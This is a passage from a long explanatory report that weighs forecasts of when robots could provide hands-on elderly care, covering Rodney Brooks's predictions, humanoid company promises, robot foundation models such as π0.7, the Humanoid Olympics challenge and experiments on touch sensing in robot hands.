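| A conversational agent that remembers long-term context and does not repeat itself | Demonstration 2023, in use 2025 | Too optimistic, because memory is still lacking |
| A robot that can get around almost any US home | Demonstration 2026, expensive product 2030, affordable product 2035 | No demonstration yet |
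| A robot that carries a parcel from a vehicle to inside the front door | Demonstration 2025, in use 2028 | No plausible demonstration |
| A robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help, such as washing and getting out of bed | 2028 | Correct, and the real date is much later |
| Dexterous robot hands that anyone can buy | 2030, and by 2040 "I hope!" | Still open, with very slow progress |

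A prediction of "no earlier than 2028" comes true whether the robot arrives in 2028 or 2100. A cautious person can score well without knowing much about the date, and Brooks scores his own predictions. His admitted errors are more informative than his successes. He now says he was a little too optimistic overall, though many readers in 2018 thought him very pessimistic. He had expected governments to see the coming shortage of carers and pay for the basic research, but they did not.

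Brooks's comments on elderly care also show why it matters which event a forecast covers. In January 2026 he acknowledged that a few laboratories had demonstrated robots for single care tasks. In the summer he wrote that nobody had a solid demonstration, meaning "one that works again and again", of even one task. Both statements can be true because he was referring to first demonstrations in January and to reliable performance in the summer.

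In 2025 Brooks added a prediction that the dexterity of robots in use will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036. This is hard to reconcile with a robot that can change a baby's nappy by 2036, unless clumsy hands are enough for the job. Metaculus forecasters give a median date of 2041 for a nappy-changing robot to be on sale, which does not necessarily conflict with his prediction.

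### What robot companies have promised

Companies have made much bolder promises. Brooks cites the chief executive of a humanoid company who said its robots would be in 10% of US households by 2030. That is about 13 million homes, more than five times the roughly 2.4 million humanoids that Bank of America's figures imply worldwide by then. The deadline is still four years away, but no company is anywhere near the production needed to meet it.

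In an older promise, a 2019 film, a large American carmaker and a humanoid robot company showed a robot getting out of a van and carrying a parcel to a front step. The robot had a wide pavement, one electric scooter in its way and three steps to climb. Seven years later, Brooks thinks the industry is not much closer to doing even this in practice.

Brooks says a slide from his own 1998 talks contains much the same sales pitch that humanoid companies use today. His company Rethink Robotics delivered thousands of robots with humanoid upper bodies between 2012 and 2018, but they went to factories, where they did not have to physically assist people.

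Some founders have become more careful. Kaan Dogrusoz of Weave Robotics said at an industry event in late 2025 that humanoids were the right idea with inadequate technology, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Brooks quotes. He compared them to the Newton, Apple's failed handheld computer. Brooks chose these few cases to support his argument, so they don't show how often robot companies miss their dates. Still, they show that a company's date for general household work deserves little weight until the company has met an easier one.

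### Moravec's paradox

The best-known explanation for the slow progress of robots comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, in the 1988 book *Mind Children*. Computers of that time could play draughts well and do intelligence tests, but they could not see and move as well as a one-year-old. This contrast became known as Moravec's paradox. Moravec argued that evolution had refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, so people do them without noticing how complicated they are. He argued that abstract reasoning is recent, so people find it hard even when it takes little computation.

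Respondents to the 2016 survey seem to have ranked tasks roughly by how hard people find them, which would explain their errors rather well. They put laundry, which most adults can do, near the start and publishable mathematics, which few can do, at the end. Their forecasts were too early for laundry and decades too late for mathematics. Brooks uses children to show that tasks people find easy can be hard for robots. A four-year-old can open a door with an unfamiliar handle, and a nine-year-old could do most of a delivery driver's job if the parcels were lighter, but robots struggle with both.

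However, the age of a skill is a poor guide to when machines will acquire it. Hearing and sight are ancient, but Levermore judged that by early 2023 AI could transcribe speech as well as people and sort pictures of unfamiliar objects into groups. It could not yet match the best students at mathematics, a far more recent skill. Within robotics, too, balance is much older than skilled use of the hands, but humanoids can already somersault on hard floors after practising for exactly those conditions. Brooks has seen no video of a humanoid handling several small objects in one hand, as people do with coins or keys.

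Selective memory may also partly explain the paradox. Tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as telling whether a light is on, surprise no one, and neither do tasks that are hard for both. People remember the surprising tasks, which are easy for one and hard for the other, and then look for a law that explains them.

Even if Moravec was right about evolution, we can't use his argument to predict whether robots will need five more years or fifty to do the physical work of nursing. In 1988 it would have applied to recognising a face as much as to dressing a stiff arm, and machines learned to recognise faces long ago. It is still a good reason not to assume that washing a patient is easy for a robot because it requires little schooling.

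### How quickly a machine can practise

A more practical explanation is that software can try things, fail and try again much faster than a robot can. The number of attempts per day is

attempts per day = machines × seconds worked per day ÷ seconds per attempt

Suppose a company has 100 robots learning to fold shirts. Each attempt takes two minutes, including the time to crumple the shirt again, and each robot works 16 hours a day:

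100 × 57,600 ÷ 120 = 48,000 attempts a day

Now suppose another company is training an AI to write code. It has 10,000 processor cores, each of which runs a program and checks the result in five seconds, day and night:

10,000 × 86,400 ÷ 5 = 172,800,000 attempts a day

The software company gets 3,600 times as many attempts, so the robots would need almost ten years to match one day of its practice. To keep up, their owner would need 360,000 robots, four times as many humanoids as Bank of America expected the whole industry to ship in 2026. These numbers are only illustrative, but changing any one of them by a factor of ten would still leave a large gap. Most of the gap comes from the number of machines, since one core makes only 36 times as many attempts as one robot, so cheaper robots would help a great deal.

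The gap is wider for hands-on care. If 100 robots helped people move or use the toilet as often as the Japanese carers did, they would make about 3,500 attempts a day, or one for every 49,000 attempts by the software company. Failures are also more dangerous, since a robot that drops a resident may break the resident's hip, while a program that crashes injures no one. Results are harder to score too, because a computer can check a program's answer, but somebody has to ask the patient whether pulling on the sleeve hurt.

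Some forecasters have recognised that fast feedback helps AI improve. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed a survey in which people predicted AI scores for the end of 2025. One test, RE-Bench, consists of open-ended machine-learning problems, and a score of 1 matches a human expert. Respondents who predicted 1.2 or more tended to mention fast feedback on such problems, among other reasons. The best score was 1.13, up from 0.61 a year earlier.

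Feedback speed can explain only part of the difference. It helps explain progress in code and formal proofs, which a computer can check, but not in translation or essays, which have no automatic test of quality. AI learned to translate and write essays largely from the enormous amount of text that people had already written, and robots have no comparable store of recorded movements. Robots can practise in simulation, with thousands of virtual copies running at once, but this helps more with walking on a hard floor than with handling cloth and skin, which are difficult to model accurately.

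The number of attempts a robot needs could also fall. A new care assistant learns to help someone out of bed in far fewer than 48,000 tries. If researchers found a method that learned as efficiently as a person, much of the gap would no longer matter. The calculation explains why robots have improved more slowly so far, but it doesn't set a minimum time for future progress.

### Who answers the surveys

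The 2016 forecasts may have been too early on laundry because few respondents worked with robots. The 2023 survey drew on five conferences and a journal, none of them devoted to robotics.

In the one direct comparison, from 2017, the computer scientist Toby Walsh asked robotics and AI experts when machines would outdo people at every task, a question almost identical to one in the 2016 survey. The median date for a 50% chance was 2065 among roboticists and 2061 among other AI experts, against 2057 among the machine-learning researchers in the 2016 survey. Grace and colleagues considered the difference tiny. In the 2016 survey, respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected such machines in 30 years, and those who took it in North America expected them in 74. That 44-year gap is more than five times the eight-year gap between Walsh's roboticists and the machine-learning researchers.

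The regional gap was also larger for some physical jobs than for others. Respondents from Asia expected AI to be able to replace surgeons about ten years earlier than those from North America did, but the two groups almost agreed on truck drivers. Walsh's comparison covers all tasks together, so roboticists could differ more about laundry or washing a patient.

Forecasters may also be biased because they know the difficulties of their own work best. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers to name a job that machines would be among the last to take over. The most common category, with 91 answers, was computing and mathematics, which is close to their own work. Scientific jobs came second with 77, and the category that includes surgeons and registered nurses came third with 56. Three years later, AI began to produce mathematical results by the hundreds.

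Roboticists may make the same mistake. Brooks has spent decades watching robots fail in untidy rooms, which gives him better information than most machine-learning researchers have, but also more reason to expect the failures to continue. His predictions about robots have been more accurate than the 2016 survey's forecast for laundry. But he is one person, and he admits he did not foresee that language models would be the next big advance in AI.

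### Are forecasters now too slow on robots?

Forecasters have often been too cautious about software. The LEAP experts underestimated progress on difficult programming problems, and a September 2025 paper by the Forecasting Research Institute found that both specialists and superforecasters had underestimated progress on tests of competition mathematics, academic knowledge and the understanding of long texts.

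Some groups forecast more accurately. The survey that Epoch AI analysed had 421 respondents, mostly early in their careers, half of whom expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for very hard mathematics problems was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They underestimated results on computer-security tasks (62% forecast, 82% actual) and simple computer use (60%, 72.6%), and overestimated them on fixing real software faults (88%, 80.9%). They also expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion.

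None of these tests involved a robot, and how far their lesson applies to robots depends on which past error the next one resembles. In November 2025, the Metaculus median forecast for a nappy-changing robot was July 2041, almost 16 years away. The 2016 researchers expected AI to need 34 years to match the best Putnam competitors, and it needed about ten at most. If the nappy forecast is wrong by the same proportion, the robot will arrive around 2030. The same researchers expected laundry folding to take about five and a half years, and it had probably not happened after nine and a half. An error of that proportion would delay the nappy-changing robot until 2052 or later.

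Laundry is a closer comparison to nursing than mathematics is, because it requires a robot to be in the room and handle soft materials with its hands. Other robot forecasts have also moved later, including those for the nappy robot on Metaculus and the household robot on Manifold. Forecasters expected progress in mathematics to take longer than it did, but that alone does not justify moving every robot forecast earlier. The case for delay is also weak, because it rests mainly on one household chore, and the researchers who were wrong about laundry made their forecast before anyone had built robots on the kind of large models that later transformed work with language.

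## The case for capable care robots within about ten years

Researchers and companies who expect capable robots soon argue that past progress is a poor guide because robots have only recently begun to improve the way language models did. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, dates the change to July 2023, when Google announced a robot model called RT-2. Lee compares RT-2 to GPT-3, the 2020 language model that could handle many tasks without separate training for each one. Claude Code, an AI agent that writes software, came five years after GPT-3. At the same pace, robots would reach a comparable stage in 2028.

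That pace isn't guaranteed, but the comparison has some support. Karol Hausman of Physical Intelligence, a company that builds AI models for robots, says in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task* that the same general-purpose learning method works for robots, vision, language and sound. If so, engineers no longer have to develop a separate technique for every garment and tool. They mainly need enough good examples, which they can buy.

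### How a vision-language-action model works

A robot foundation model is a large model trained on broad data, then adapted to control robots in particular tasks. One common kind, the vision-language-action model, turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Carolina Parada, head of robotics at Google DeepMind, told Quanta Magazine (2026) that such a model can respond to "I'm thirsty" by generating the steps for fetching a drink. Three years earlier, programmers had to write those steps by hand.

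Physical Intelligence's π0.7, from April 2026, is a well-documented example. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) built it on Gemma 3, a Google model with 4 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) that had already learned from images and text. Gemma 3 could recognise a shirt or a teapot before it controlled a robot.

Next, the researchers trained it on recorded examples, many from teleoperation, in which an operator guides the robot's arms through a task while a computer saves the camera images, the joint positions and the movements. People then label each stretch of the recording with a phrase such as "open the fridge door", score the quality of the whole attempt from 1 to 5 and mark any mistakes. With these labels, the model can also learn from clumsy and failed attempts, because it learns to tell them apart from good ones. When the robot is working, its instructions always specify quality 5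 and no mistakes.

The model learns from the examples by predicting what the robot did next. In simplified form, training adjusts the parameters to make this quantity as large as possible, on average:

log p(a₁, a₂, …, a₅₀ | images, joint positions, instruction)

Here a₁ to a₅₀ are the next 50 movements in a recording, and p is the probability that the model gives them. Language models train in much the same way, except that they predict the next piece of text. In π0.7, an extra component with 860 million parameters produces all 50 movements together, starting from random numbers and refining them in five rounds. It can therefore produce one way of doing a task instead of an average of several. If half the operators reached around a cup to the left and half to the right, copying the average would knock the cup over.

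Most of the robots make 50 movements a second, so each prediction covers one second. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 movements, which takes up to half a second, then makes a new prediction from fresh images. That is fast enough for folding a towel, but a patient can tense up or pull away in that time, so a care robot would probably also need a faster way to react.

### Learning from practice

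Robots trained only by copying people often learn to succeed half the time but rarely become reliable. Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* (2025), a paper on an earlier model, attributes this to errors that build on one another. If a robot grips something slightly wrong, the scene no longer quite matches the examples it learned from, so its next mistake is likely to be bigger.

A simplified calculation shows how low a robot's error rate must be for it to work reliably. Suppose a task takes 100 predictions, and each has a 0.7% chance of an error that ruins the attempt. The robot succeeds about half the time, since 0.993¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.50. To succeed 95% of the time, it needs an error rate of about 0.05%, nearly 14 times lower.

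Physical Intelligence tackled this in two ways. Operators watched the robot and took over when it went wrong, which produced examples of how to recover from its own mistakes. The robot also practised alone, while a second model, called a value function, estimated how many steps it had left to finish the task. Movements that lowered this estimate counted as good. If the robot picked up part of an espresso machine at a bad angle and later couldn't insert it, the value function could trace the failure to the grip.

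This training more than doubled the robot's success rate at making espresso and its number of successes per hour. The robot made drinks from 5:30 a.m. to 11:30 p.m., and in another trial it folded 50 unfamiliar items of laundry in a home that was new to it.

The earlier model needed separate training for each of these jobs. Ai and colleagues added recordings of that model's practice to the training data for π0.7, which then matched the specialised versions at espresso, laundry and box-building without extra training for each task. It also folded T-shirts with a robot that had never been used in laundry training, about as well as expert operators did on their first attempts with that robot. This suggests that a care-robot company could perfect feeding and dressing separately, then combine both skills in one model.

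### The Humanoid Olympics

Benjie Holson, a roboticist, thought that robots would need new techniques to go far beyond folding laundry. In September 2025 he filmed himself doing 15 household tasks and challenged robot makers to match him. *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* required an uncut video, at normal speed, of a general-purpose robot working autonomously. The robot could take up to ten times as long as Holson had. The first robot to succeed won the medal, even if it succeeded only once.

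Holson chose tasks to expose four weaknesses. Operators could not feel the forces on the robots' wrists and had little control over individual fingers. The robots had no sense of touch and seemed to be accurate only to within one to three centimetres. Holson expected robots to be able to pass through the easiest door by December and to hang up a dress shirt in three to ten years. He later said he had expected the most difficult tasks to take a year or a year and a half, which is not entirely consistent with his dress shirt forecast.

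IHMC Robotics won the first medal by mid-October, with a robot that went through the door in 18 seconds. On 22 December, Physical Intelligence announced that it had completed most of the other tasks. It completed every task below except the five with a note in brackets.

| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Push door with a round knob (IHMC Robotics) | Self-closing push door (unclaimed) | Self-closing pull door |
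| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt | Turn a sock inside out | Hang a dress shirt (unclaimed) |
| Tools | Clean a window with spray and paper towels | Make a peanut butter sandwich | Use a key |
| Fingertips | Roll matched socks (Sunday Robotics) | Use a dog poop bag | Peel an orange (only with a tool) |
| Wet work | Wipe a worktop with a sponge | Clean peanut butter off its own gripper | Wash a greasy pan |

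Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* credits the company with 11 of the 15 tasks. That total presumably includes peeling an orange, which the company itself did not count because the rules banned tools. Machine Heart's *How a Chinese Company Swept the Embodied Intelligence Olympics* reports that a robot from another company, Star Motion Era, has since peeled one without a tool in 1 minute 47 seconds, but does not report how often the robot failed.

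Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports that, on average, the company's robots succeeded 52% of the time and got 72% of the way through a task. Most tasks needed less than nine hours of new data. The company made some tasks easier. For example, its robot picked up the key from a table, whereas Holson had wanted someone to drop it into the robot's hand. The dress shirt task was impossible because the gripper was too wide to fit inside the sleeve. This would also be a problem for dressing patients, since carers often reach through a sleeve to find the person's hand.

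The best evidence for the optimists is a comparison in this work. The company gave the same new examples to an ordinary image-and-text model that had never learned to control robots. That model failed at every task and got only 9% of the way through on average, while the model that had already practiced other jobs succeeded about half the time. If earlier practice also helps with care, a robot could learn to put a sock on someone's foot partly by handling socks in a laundry room.

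Holson was also surprised that the robots succeeded without force sensors and with only simple two-part grippers. Instead, cameras on their wrists showed the rubber fingertips and objects bending under pressure. It is much less certain that cameras can replace touch when the object is a person's skin.

Holson told Scientific American that he used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now thinks "at least six", or 2032 at the earliest. He had expected it to take much longer for a robot to do anything useful in a home, even in a demonstration. He pointed out that Waymo's driverless cars were on the roads in 2009 but that he couldn't buy a ride until 2024. If home robots also take 15 years to get from demonstration to sale, they will arrive around 2040, a year before the Metaculus median for a nappy-changing robot.

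He still sees reliability and safety as the main obstacles. A robot that can turn one sock inside out may fail with a different sock, table or lighting. He thinks each step towards coping with such changes takes about ten times as much data.

### The harder second set

Holson responded with 15 harder tasks in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*. Robots must catch a thrown egg, fry one and separate a yolk. They must clean up ketchup without leaving residue, hammer in a nail and throw a yo-yo. They must also make a bed, fit a bottom sheet and put on a duvet cover, for which the ten-times rule allows 46 minutes. The fingertip tasks are opening a granola bar, turning to page 67 of a paperback and sorting a poker hand. Finally, a robot must help a person carry a coffee table through a door, take out the rubbish, and get into a car and buckle its own seat belt.

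Several of these tasks are closer to care work than the first set. Ward staff change bedding and open food packets every day. To carry the table, the robot has to adjust to another person's movements, as it would when helping someone out of a chair, although a person being helped may also cry out or go limp.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have won a medal for any of the new tasks, but results elsewhere suggest that some are within reach. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that Figure's humanoids made beds, folded towels and tidied living rooms in 30 unfamiliar homes, completing 56% of attempts. Hammering still seems hard, since robots at a separate competition in August broke sprinting records but struggled to hammer nails, according to Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids' rapid progress* (2026).

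Robots completed the first set of tasks in about three months, but the second has remained unfinished for much longer. Holson may have found tasks that need new techniques, or companies may have lost interest in his medals because they had already shown what they wanted to show.

### What robotics leaders predict

In September 2025 Sergey Levine, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of Physical Intelligence, agreed that five years was "a good median" for a robot that could run a household without help, according to Patel in *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*. That would be 2030, two years before the Metaculus median for a reliable household robot.

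Levine gave this number reluctantly, after Patel kept asking for a narrower range. He had just said that less than ten years was reasonable "if we work on it and we're a bit lucky" and if things went to plan. Because that forecast depends on luck, it is closer to a good outcome than to a median one. When Patel suggested that such a robot could do most manual jobs, Levine would not estimate what share of physical work robots could do in five years.

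He was more interested in when robots would start doing useful work and learning from it, which he hoped would take only one or two years. That hope has held up fairly well. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes an autonomous wheel loader that fills dump trucks at a commercial site in Utah. Another company got its robot to smooth machine parts after four days of work with the model. Neither job involves handling a person's body, and Physical Intelligence writes that practical uses of robots "are not easy".

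Other leaders have been vaguer. Robert Playter, chief executive of Boston Dynamics, said that robots would enter homes in perhaps five to ten years, according to *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*, a newsletter from early 2026. That means roughly 2031 to 2036, though robots could enter homes without being able to do much there. At an industry summit in December 2025, one backer of humanoids told Fortune (2025) that the only question was how long they would take, but many people at the event doubted that truly humanlike robots would catch on soon.

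In July 2025 Elon Musk said that Tesla's Optimus could be like a "24 hour day nurse or helper" for people who need physical help, as reported in *Elon Musk Says New Tesla Optimus Robot Could be a Nurse*. In the quoted remark, he didn't say when this would be possible or what the robot would do for a patient. The same article describes trouble with the robot's hands, overheating joints and short battery life, and says that production was far below Tesla's target of 5,000 robots by the end of 2025. Musk's remark is better evidence of Tesla's ambitions than of when a robot could provide physical care.

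All these people except Holson were speaking for companies or investors that gain when others believe robots are coming soon. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence had no revenue but was in talks to raise at least $1 billion at a valuation of about $20 billion (Dina, 2026, *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*). Tesla plans to turn over factory space to Optimus. The companies' leaders also see unpublished results, so their forecasts deserve some weight, but it makes sense to treat the dates as early estimates. Holson's change of mind is more persuasive because he had publicly bet on slower progress and lost.

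### From chores to hands-on care

None of these leaders has given a date for human-level hands-on care. The case for reaching it by about 2036 is therefore an extrapolation from household robots and depends on how much robots would still have to learn.

The amount of data needed may be manageable. At nine hours per task, an operator could record examples of all 33 tasks on the US list for nursing assistants in about 300 hours. By Holson's rule of thumb, each step towards coping with new conditions takes about ten times as much data. Two such steps, perhaps one for new rooms and one for new patients, would bring the total to 30,000 hours, which 15 operators working full time could record in about a year. A company with $1 billion could afford many times that amount of work.

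The estimate leaves out several difficulties. Nine hours per task produced a success rate of only about half, and turning a patient may need far more examples than washing a pan. Companies would also need people willing to let an unreliable robot handle them. They could begin with mannequins and healthy volunteers, but neither would react like a frightened person with dementia.

Video of people at work could supply more training examples without a robot having to handle anyone. Dyna Robotics (2026) trained a model on more than a million hours of first-person video and reports that robots improve predictably as the amount of human data grows. Carers could record similar video with wearable cameras if patients agreed. The video would show where a carer's hands go, but not directly how hard they press.

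Robots would also need to be stronger and faster. Many of the arms in the π0.7 experiments are lightweight, but laying a patient down can take about 200 newtons of force. Speed matters more in care than it did in Holson's contest, because a robot that took ten times as long as a carer to help a frail person up from a seat would leave them half-standing for almost 30 seconds.

Optimists expect robots to take on this work gradually. Levine compares them to coding assistants, which began by completing a few lines and later wrote whole sections of a program. A robot might make coffee at first and eventually run the coffee shop. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) describes a similar start in care homes in 2036, with humanoids that carry food, collect laundry and make beds. Staff still do much of the personal care in this optimistic scenario, including helping residents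 with their meals and keeping them company.

Carers could teach robots on the job. Levine's team found that a sufficiently capable robot could learn from spoken instructions such as "pick up the cup", so a carer would not need to operate its arms. Robots can also improve with experience at work. When Physical Intelligence added data from Weave Robotics, which makes laundry-folding robots, to its model's early training, people had to step in half as often per load. A care home's robots could improve in the same way, starting with sheets and meal trays and moving on to helping residents with socks, sleeves and washing. Some proponents also expect AI to speed up robotics research.

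This plan is weakest where the robot has to touch people. Levine argues that household robots will advance faster than driverless cars did because a robot can break a dish and learn from the mistake, while a car can't safely learn by crashing. Lifting a patient is much more like driving in this respect, and Levine accepts that some tasks are too dangerous for trial and error. He replies that AI models now have enough common sense to foresee many accidents, such as someone slipping on a wet floor. It is less clear that they can tell from a stiffening arm whether a patient is frightened, in pain or about to fall.

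Companies would have about six years to get from housework to hands-on care by 2036 if Levine is right about 2030, and four at most if Holson's minimum is right. That might be enough for handing over drinks, feeding a cooperative patient or putting on loose clothes, where the robot can stop and try again. It looks very short for moving a frightened person from bed to chair, because stopping can be as dangerous as carrying on once the person's weight is off the bed.

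## The case that hands, touch and balance will take decades

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), Rodney Brooks called it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to match people at manual work within decades, because their hands can barely feel and their legs make them dangerous to stand beside. He thinks the companies building them are collecting the wrong data. If he is right, a larger model trained on more video would solve neither problem.

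He also has a commercial interest. His current company builds wheeled robots for warehouses, and investors have asked him why it builds them if humanoids will soon do everything.

### What video leaves out

Figure and Tesla both said in 2025 that they would train humanoids on video of people doing everyday tasks. Brooks objects that such video shows how a hand moves but not what it feels. The hairless skin of a human hand contains about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Some detect dents in the skin, which lets a person feel shape and texture. Others detect the skin stretching or the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. Sensors in the muscles and tendons also detect force.

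Brooks illustrates this with two films from the laboratory of Roland Johansson, who studies touch at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips have been anaesthetised. She fails several times to pick up a match, fumbles to turn it round, and takes about four times as long, although she can see normally and still has feeling in the rest of her hand.

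The films show how much people rely on touch, but they are weaker evidence about robots. The woman had learned the task with touch and then suddenly lost that sense, whereas a robot that never had touch might learn another method. A reader of the essay mentioned a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and has a job. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from what factory work or nursing requires.

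His more original argument is that machine learning worked so well for speech, images and language because engineers first put the data into a useful form, even though these systems seem to learn from raw data. Telephone engineers had already worked out which parts of a sound a distant listener needs to understand speech. Image-recognition networks copied part of the structure of animals' visual systems. Language models learn from writing, which people invented to carry language across time and distance. Nobody has developed an equivalent for touch, so a nurse can't record the feel of a good vein and play it back to a student.

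Brooks also doubts that robots are learning the right thing from their data. Most learn to choose their next action directly from what they sense at that moment, whereas people seem to follow a plan and adjust it by touch, as a nurse does when inserting a cannula.

The weakest part of the case is its timescale. Brooks writes that profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away, because no laboratory has yet demonstrated real dexterity. That figure is a rule of thumb from a long career, and the argument about touch does not imply ten years rather than four or forty. Brooks also admits that experts wrongly expected language models to need experience of the physical world. He cited Holson's 15 household tasks as things robots could not do, and three months later Physical Intelligence had completed most of them without touch sensors.

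Touch data has also become less scarce. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (Pei, 2026) describes a model trained on about 3,000 hours of recordings from 21 kinds of touch sensor. It also describes handheld devices with touch-sensitive fingertips that have recorded more than 10,000 hours of data. *VTAM* (2026) mentions models trained on over 30,000 hours of robot data, most of it combining vision and touch. That is still only 3% of the million hours of video that Dyna Robotics used, and different sensors produce different signals, so a robot with one kind of hand can't easily learn from recordings made with another.

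Many of the usual recording methods also fail to capture forces. *The Developments and Challenges towards Dexterous and Embodied Robotic Manipulation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists several teleoperation systems that give the operator no force feedback. The operator therefore has to judge contact by eye, and the robot learns to do the same.

### Fingers that wear out

Even with perfect touch data, a robot would need a hand that could use it. The table compares a human hand with some of the robot hands Pei covers. Most of the robot figures come from manufacturers, and no single robot hand has all of them.

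| | Human hand | Recent robot hands |
|---|---|---|
| Touch | About 17,000 pressure receptors | 1,500 sensing points on Xiaomi's hand |
| Independent movements | More than 20 | 6 on cheap hands, 20 to 22 on the best |
| Grip | A few hundred newtons in a healthy adult | 70 newtons for BrainCo's Revo 3 |
| Lifetime | Decades, with self-repair | 300,000 to 500,000 grasps for leading products |
| Price | Not applicable | Under $1,000 to over $100,000 |

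The number of joints no longer looks like a serious obstacle. Experts mostly agree that about 20 independent movements are enough for human-level dexterity, and Unitree sells a hand with 22 for about $6,500. A hand's sensor count alone is also a poor guide to its performance. One team built an experimental fingertip with about 8.3 million sensing points, while another removed 71 of the 92 sensors from a robot hand and kept 93% of its performance.

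Durability is a more serious problem. Companies that install robots report that some popular hands fail after about 50 grasps of a 5-kilogram object. A carer in the Japanese homes that Kato and colleagues studied would exceed that within a day if each hand gripped firmly twice whenever the carer helped someone move or use the toilet.

Better hands would last longer but could still be expensive. At the pace Qian and colleagues measured, a carer starts about 480 activities in an eight-hour shift. Suppose each takes four grasps with each hand:

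480 × 4 = 1,920 grasps a day

300,000 ÷ 1,920 ≈ 156 days

The Wuji Hand costs about $16,000, and its maker claims it lasts more than 300,000 grasps. If it lasted exactly that long, replacing a pair that works one shift every day would cost about $75,000 a year. Many grasps in care are light, so the real cost might be lower, but manufacturers rarely publish the loads their ratings are based on.

A care robot may not need humanlike hands, since two-part grippers were enough for most of Holson's tasks and have far fewer parts to break. A robot could lift a patient with padded forearms and use its fingers only for small objects such as buttons and spoons. Pei also cites a review of 125 papers which concluded that copying human anatomy does not help a robot turn objects within its hand. The difficulty of building delicate fingers is therefore a weaker reason to expect a wait of decades than the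 lack of touch.

### Why skin and veins are harder than towels

A robot can fold a towel well without a sense of touch, because it can see whether its gripper is holding the cloth, a grip two centimetres from the ideal place still works, and pulling too hard does no harm.

In care work, a robot often can't see the point of contact. When a carer slides a hand under a patient's back, the patient's body hides the hand. When a carer guides a patient's wrist through a sleeve, the fabric hides the carer's hand. A vein lies under the skin, so the nurse has to feel the needle enter it.

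Cameras can replace some of this information. They are also the easier option, since Holson told Scientific American that touch sensors are far worse, more expensive and more delicate. Judging force from a wrist camera is simple when the squashed material behaves like a spring:

force = stiffness × distance squashed

A camera can measure how far a robot's rubber fingertips compress. Engineers know how stiff the rubber is, so the robot can estimate the force whenever its fingertips are in view. It can't do this when they are under a patient's hip. It can't rely on the dent in the patient's skin instead, because skin over a thigh muscle is much softer than skin over a shin, so very different forces can make the same dent.

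Camera images may also not show whether a sleeve has caught or a muscle has tightened. Sensors in the robot's joints could help, without artificial skin. The robot could slow down and measure whether the resistance falls, as it tends to in people with paratonia but not when cloth is caught. But joint sensors would not show where on the arm the robot was pressing, and Brooks argues that some sensors have to be in the surface that makes contact.

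### Robots with and without touch

The clearest direct test of the value of touch comes from the Toyota Research Institute. In *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras*, Yang, Tangri and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm on about 200 successful examples of each task and varied only what it could sense. Every version had cameras that viewed the scene, and some also had a wrist camera, cheap touch pads inside the gripper, or both. The table shows how often each version succeeded in 60 attempts.

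| Task | Scene cameras only | With wrist camera | With touch | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take a marker pen out of an opaque bag | 22% | 50% | 82% | 72% |
| Push a plug into a socket | 15% | 33% | 47% | 50% |
| Wipe a whiteboard | 22% | 47% | 72% | 65% |

Touch helped most with the bag, which hides the fingers much as a sleeve or a patient's back does. It made no difference when the robot put a solid block in a box, which it could see clearly. The results partly support both sides. Wrist cameras recovered about half of the benefit of touch, but the touch pads were much better for hidden contact. The experiment used one robot, one kind of sensor and one training run for each version, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

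In *ContactBench 1.0*, Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found almost no benefit from adding touch. They compared two camera-only models with touch-equipped versions of each, and all four had a wrist camera. One camera-only model tightened a screw with an Allen key in 17 of 30 attempts, while its touch-equipped version succeeded in three. The touch version often stopped early because it treated the key slipping in its grip as a sign that the screw was tight. The people who recorded the training examples felt around for the holes when a charger's pins missed the socket, but none of the robots learned to do this, even those with touch.

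The robots in these tests also pushed hard. While threading a nut onto a screw, the same touch-equipped model pushed with more than 40 newtons of force in 83% of attempts, compared with 27% for its camera-only version. Forty newtons is at least 15 times the force on a needle entering a vein. The touch sensors covered only the inside of the fingertips, so they did not detect collisions with the back of the fingers, which could also hurt a patient.

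Touch helped one model adapt. Xiang and colleagues trained the robots on a doorknob that had to turn 60 degrees, then tested them on an identical-looking one that had to turn 72. Three of the models kept turning about as far as before and succeeded roughly half as often. One touch-equipped model turned the knob further and opened the door 80% of the time. A nursing robot would need to adjust in the same way for two patients' arms that look the same but differ in stiffness.

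Other experiments suggest that the benefit depends on how the robot learns to use touch. In *VT-WAM* (2026), a model that learned to predict how its touch sensors would deform as it moved completed 82% of attempts at tasks such as working against a surface. A model that only received touch readings completed 33%, slightly fewer than a camera-only model. *Unified Visual-Tactile-Action Modeling from Human Demonstrations for Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) reports 70% success for a robot trained partly on recordings of human touch. Success fell to 42% when the model still received touch readings but was not trained to predict future touch, and to 26% with cameras alone, though each robot made only ten attempts per task. Brooks therefore seems right that robots have to learn the right thing as well as collect the right data, but researchers found a promising way to do this within about a year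 of his essay.

Extra training can help a robot more than a sense of touch does. In *ViTacWorld* (2026), training on extra examples generated by an AI model raised the success rate by 36.5 percentage points for a robot with touch and by 34.5 points for one without.

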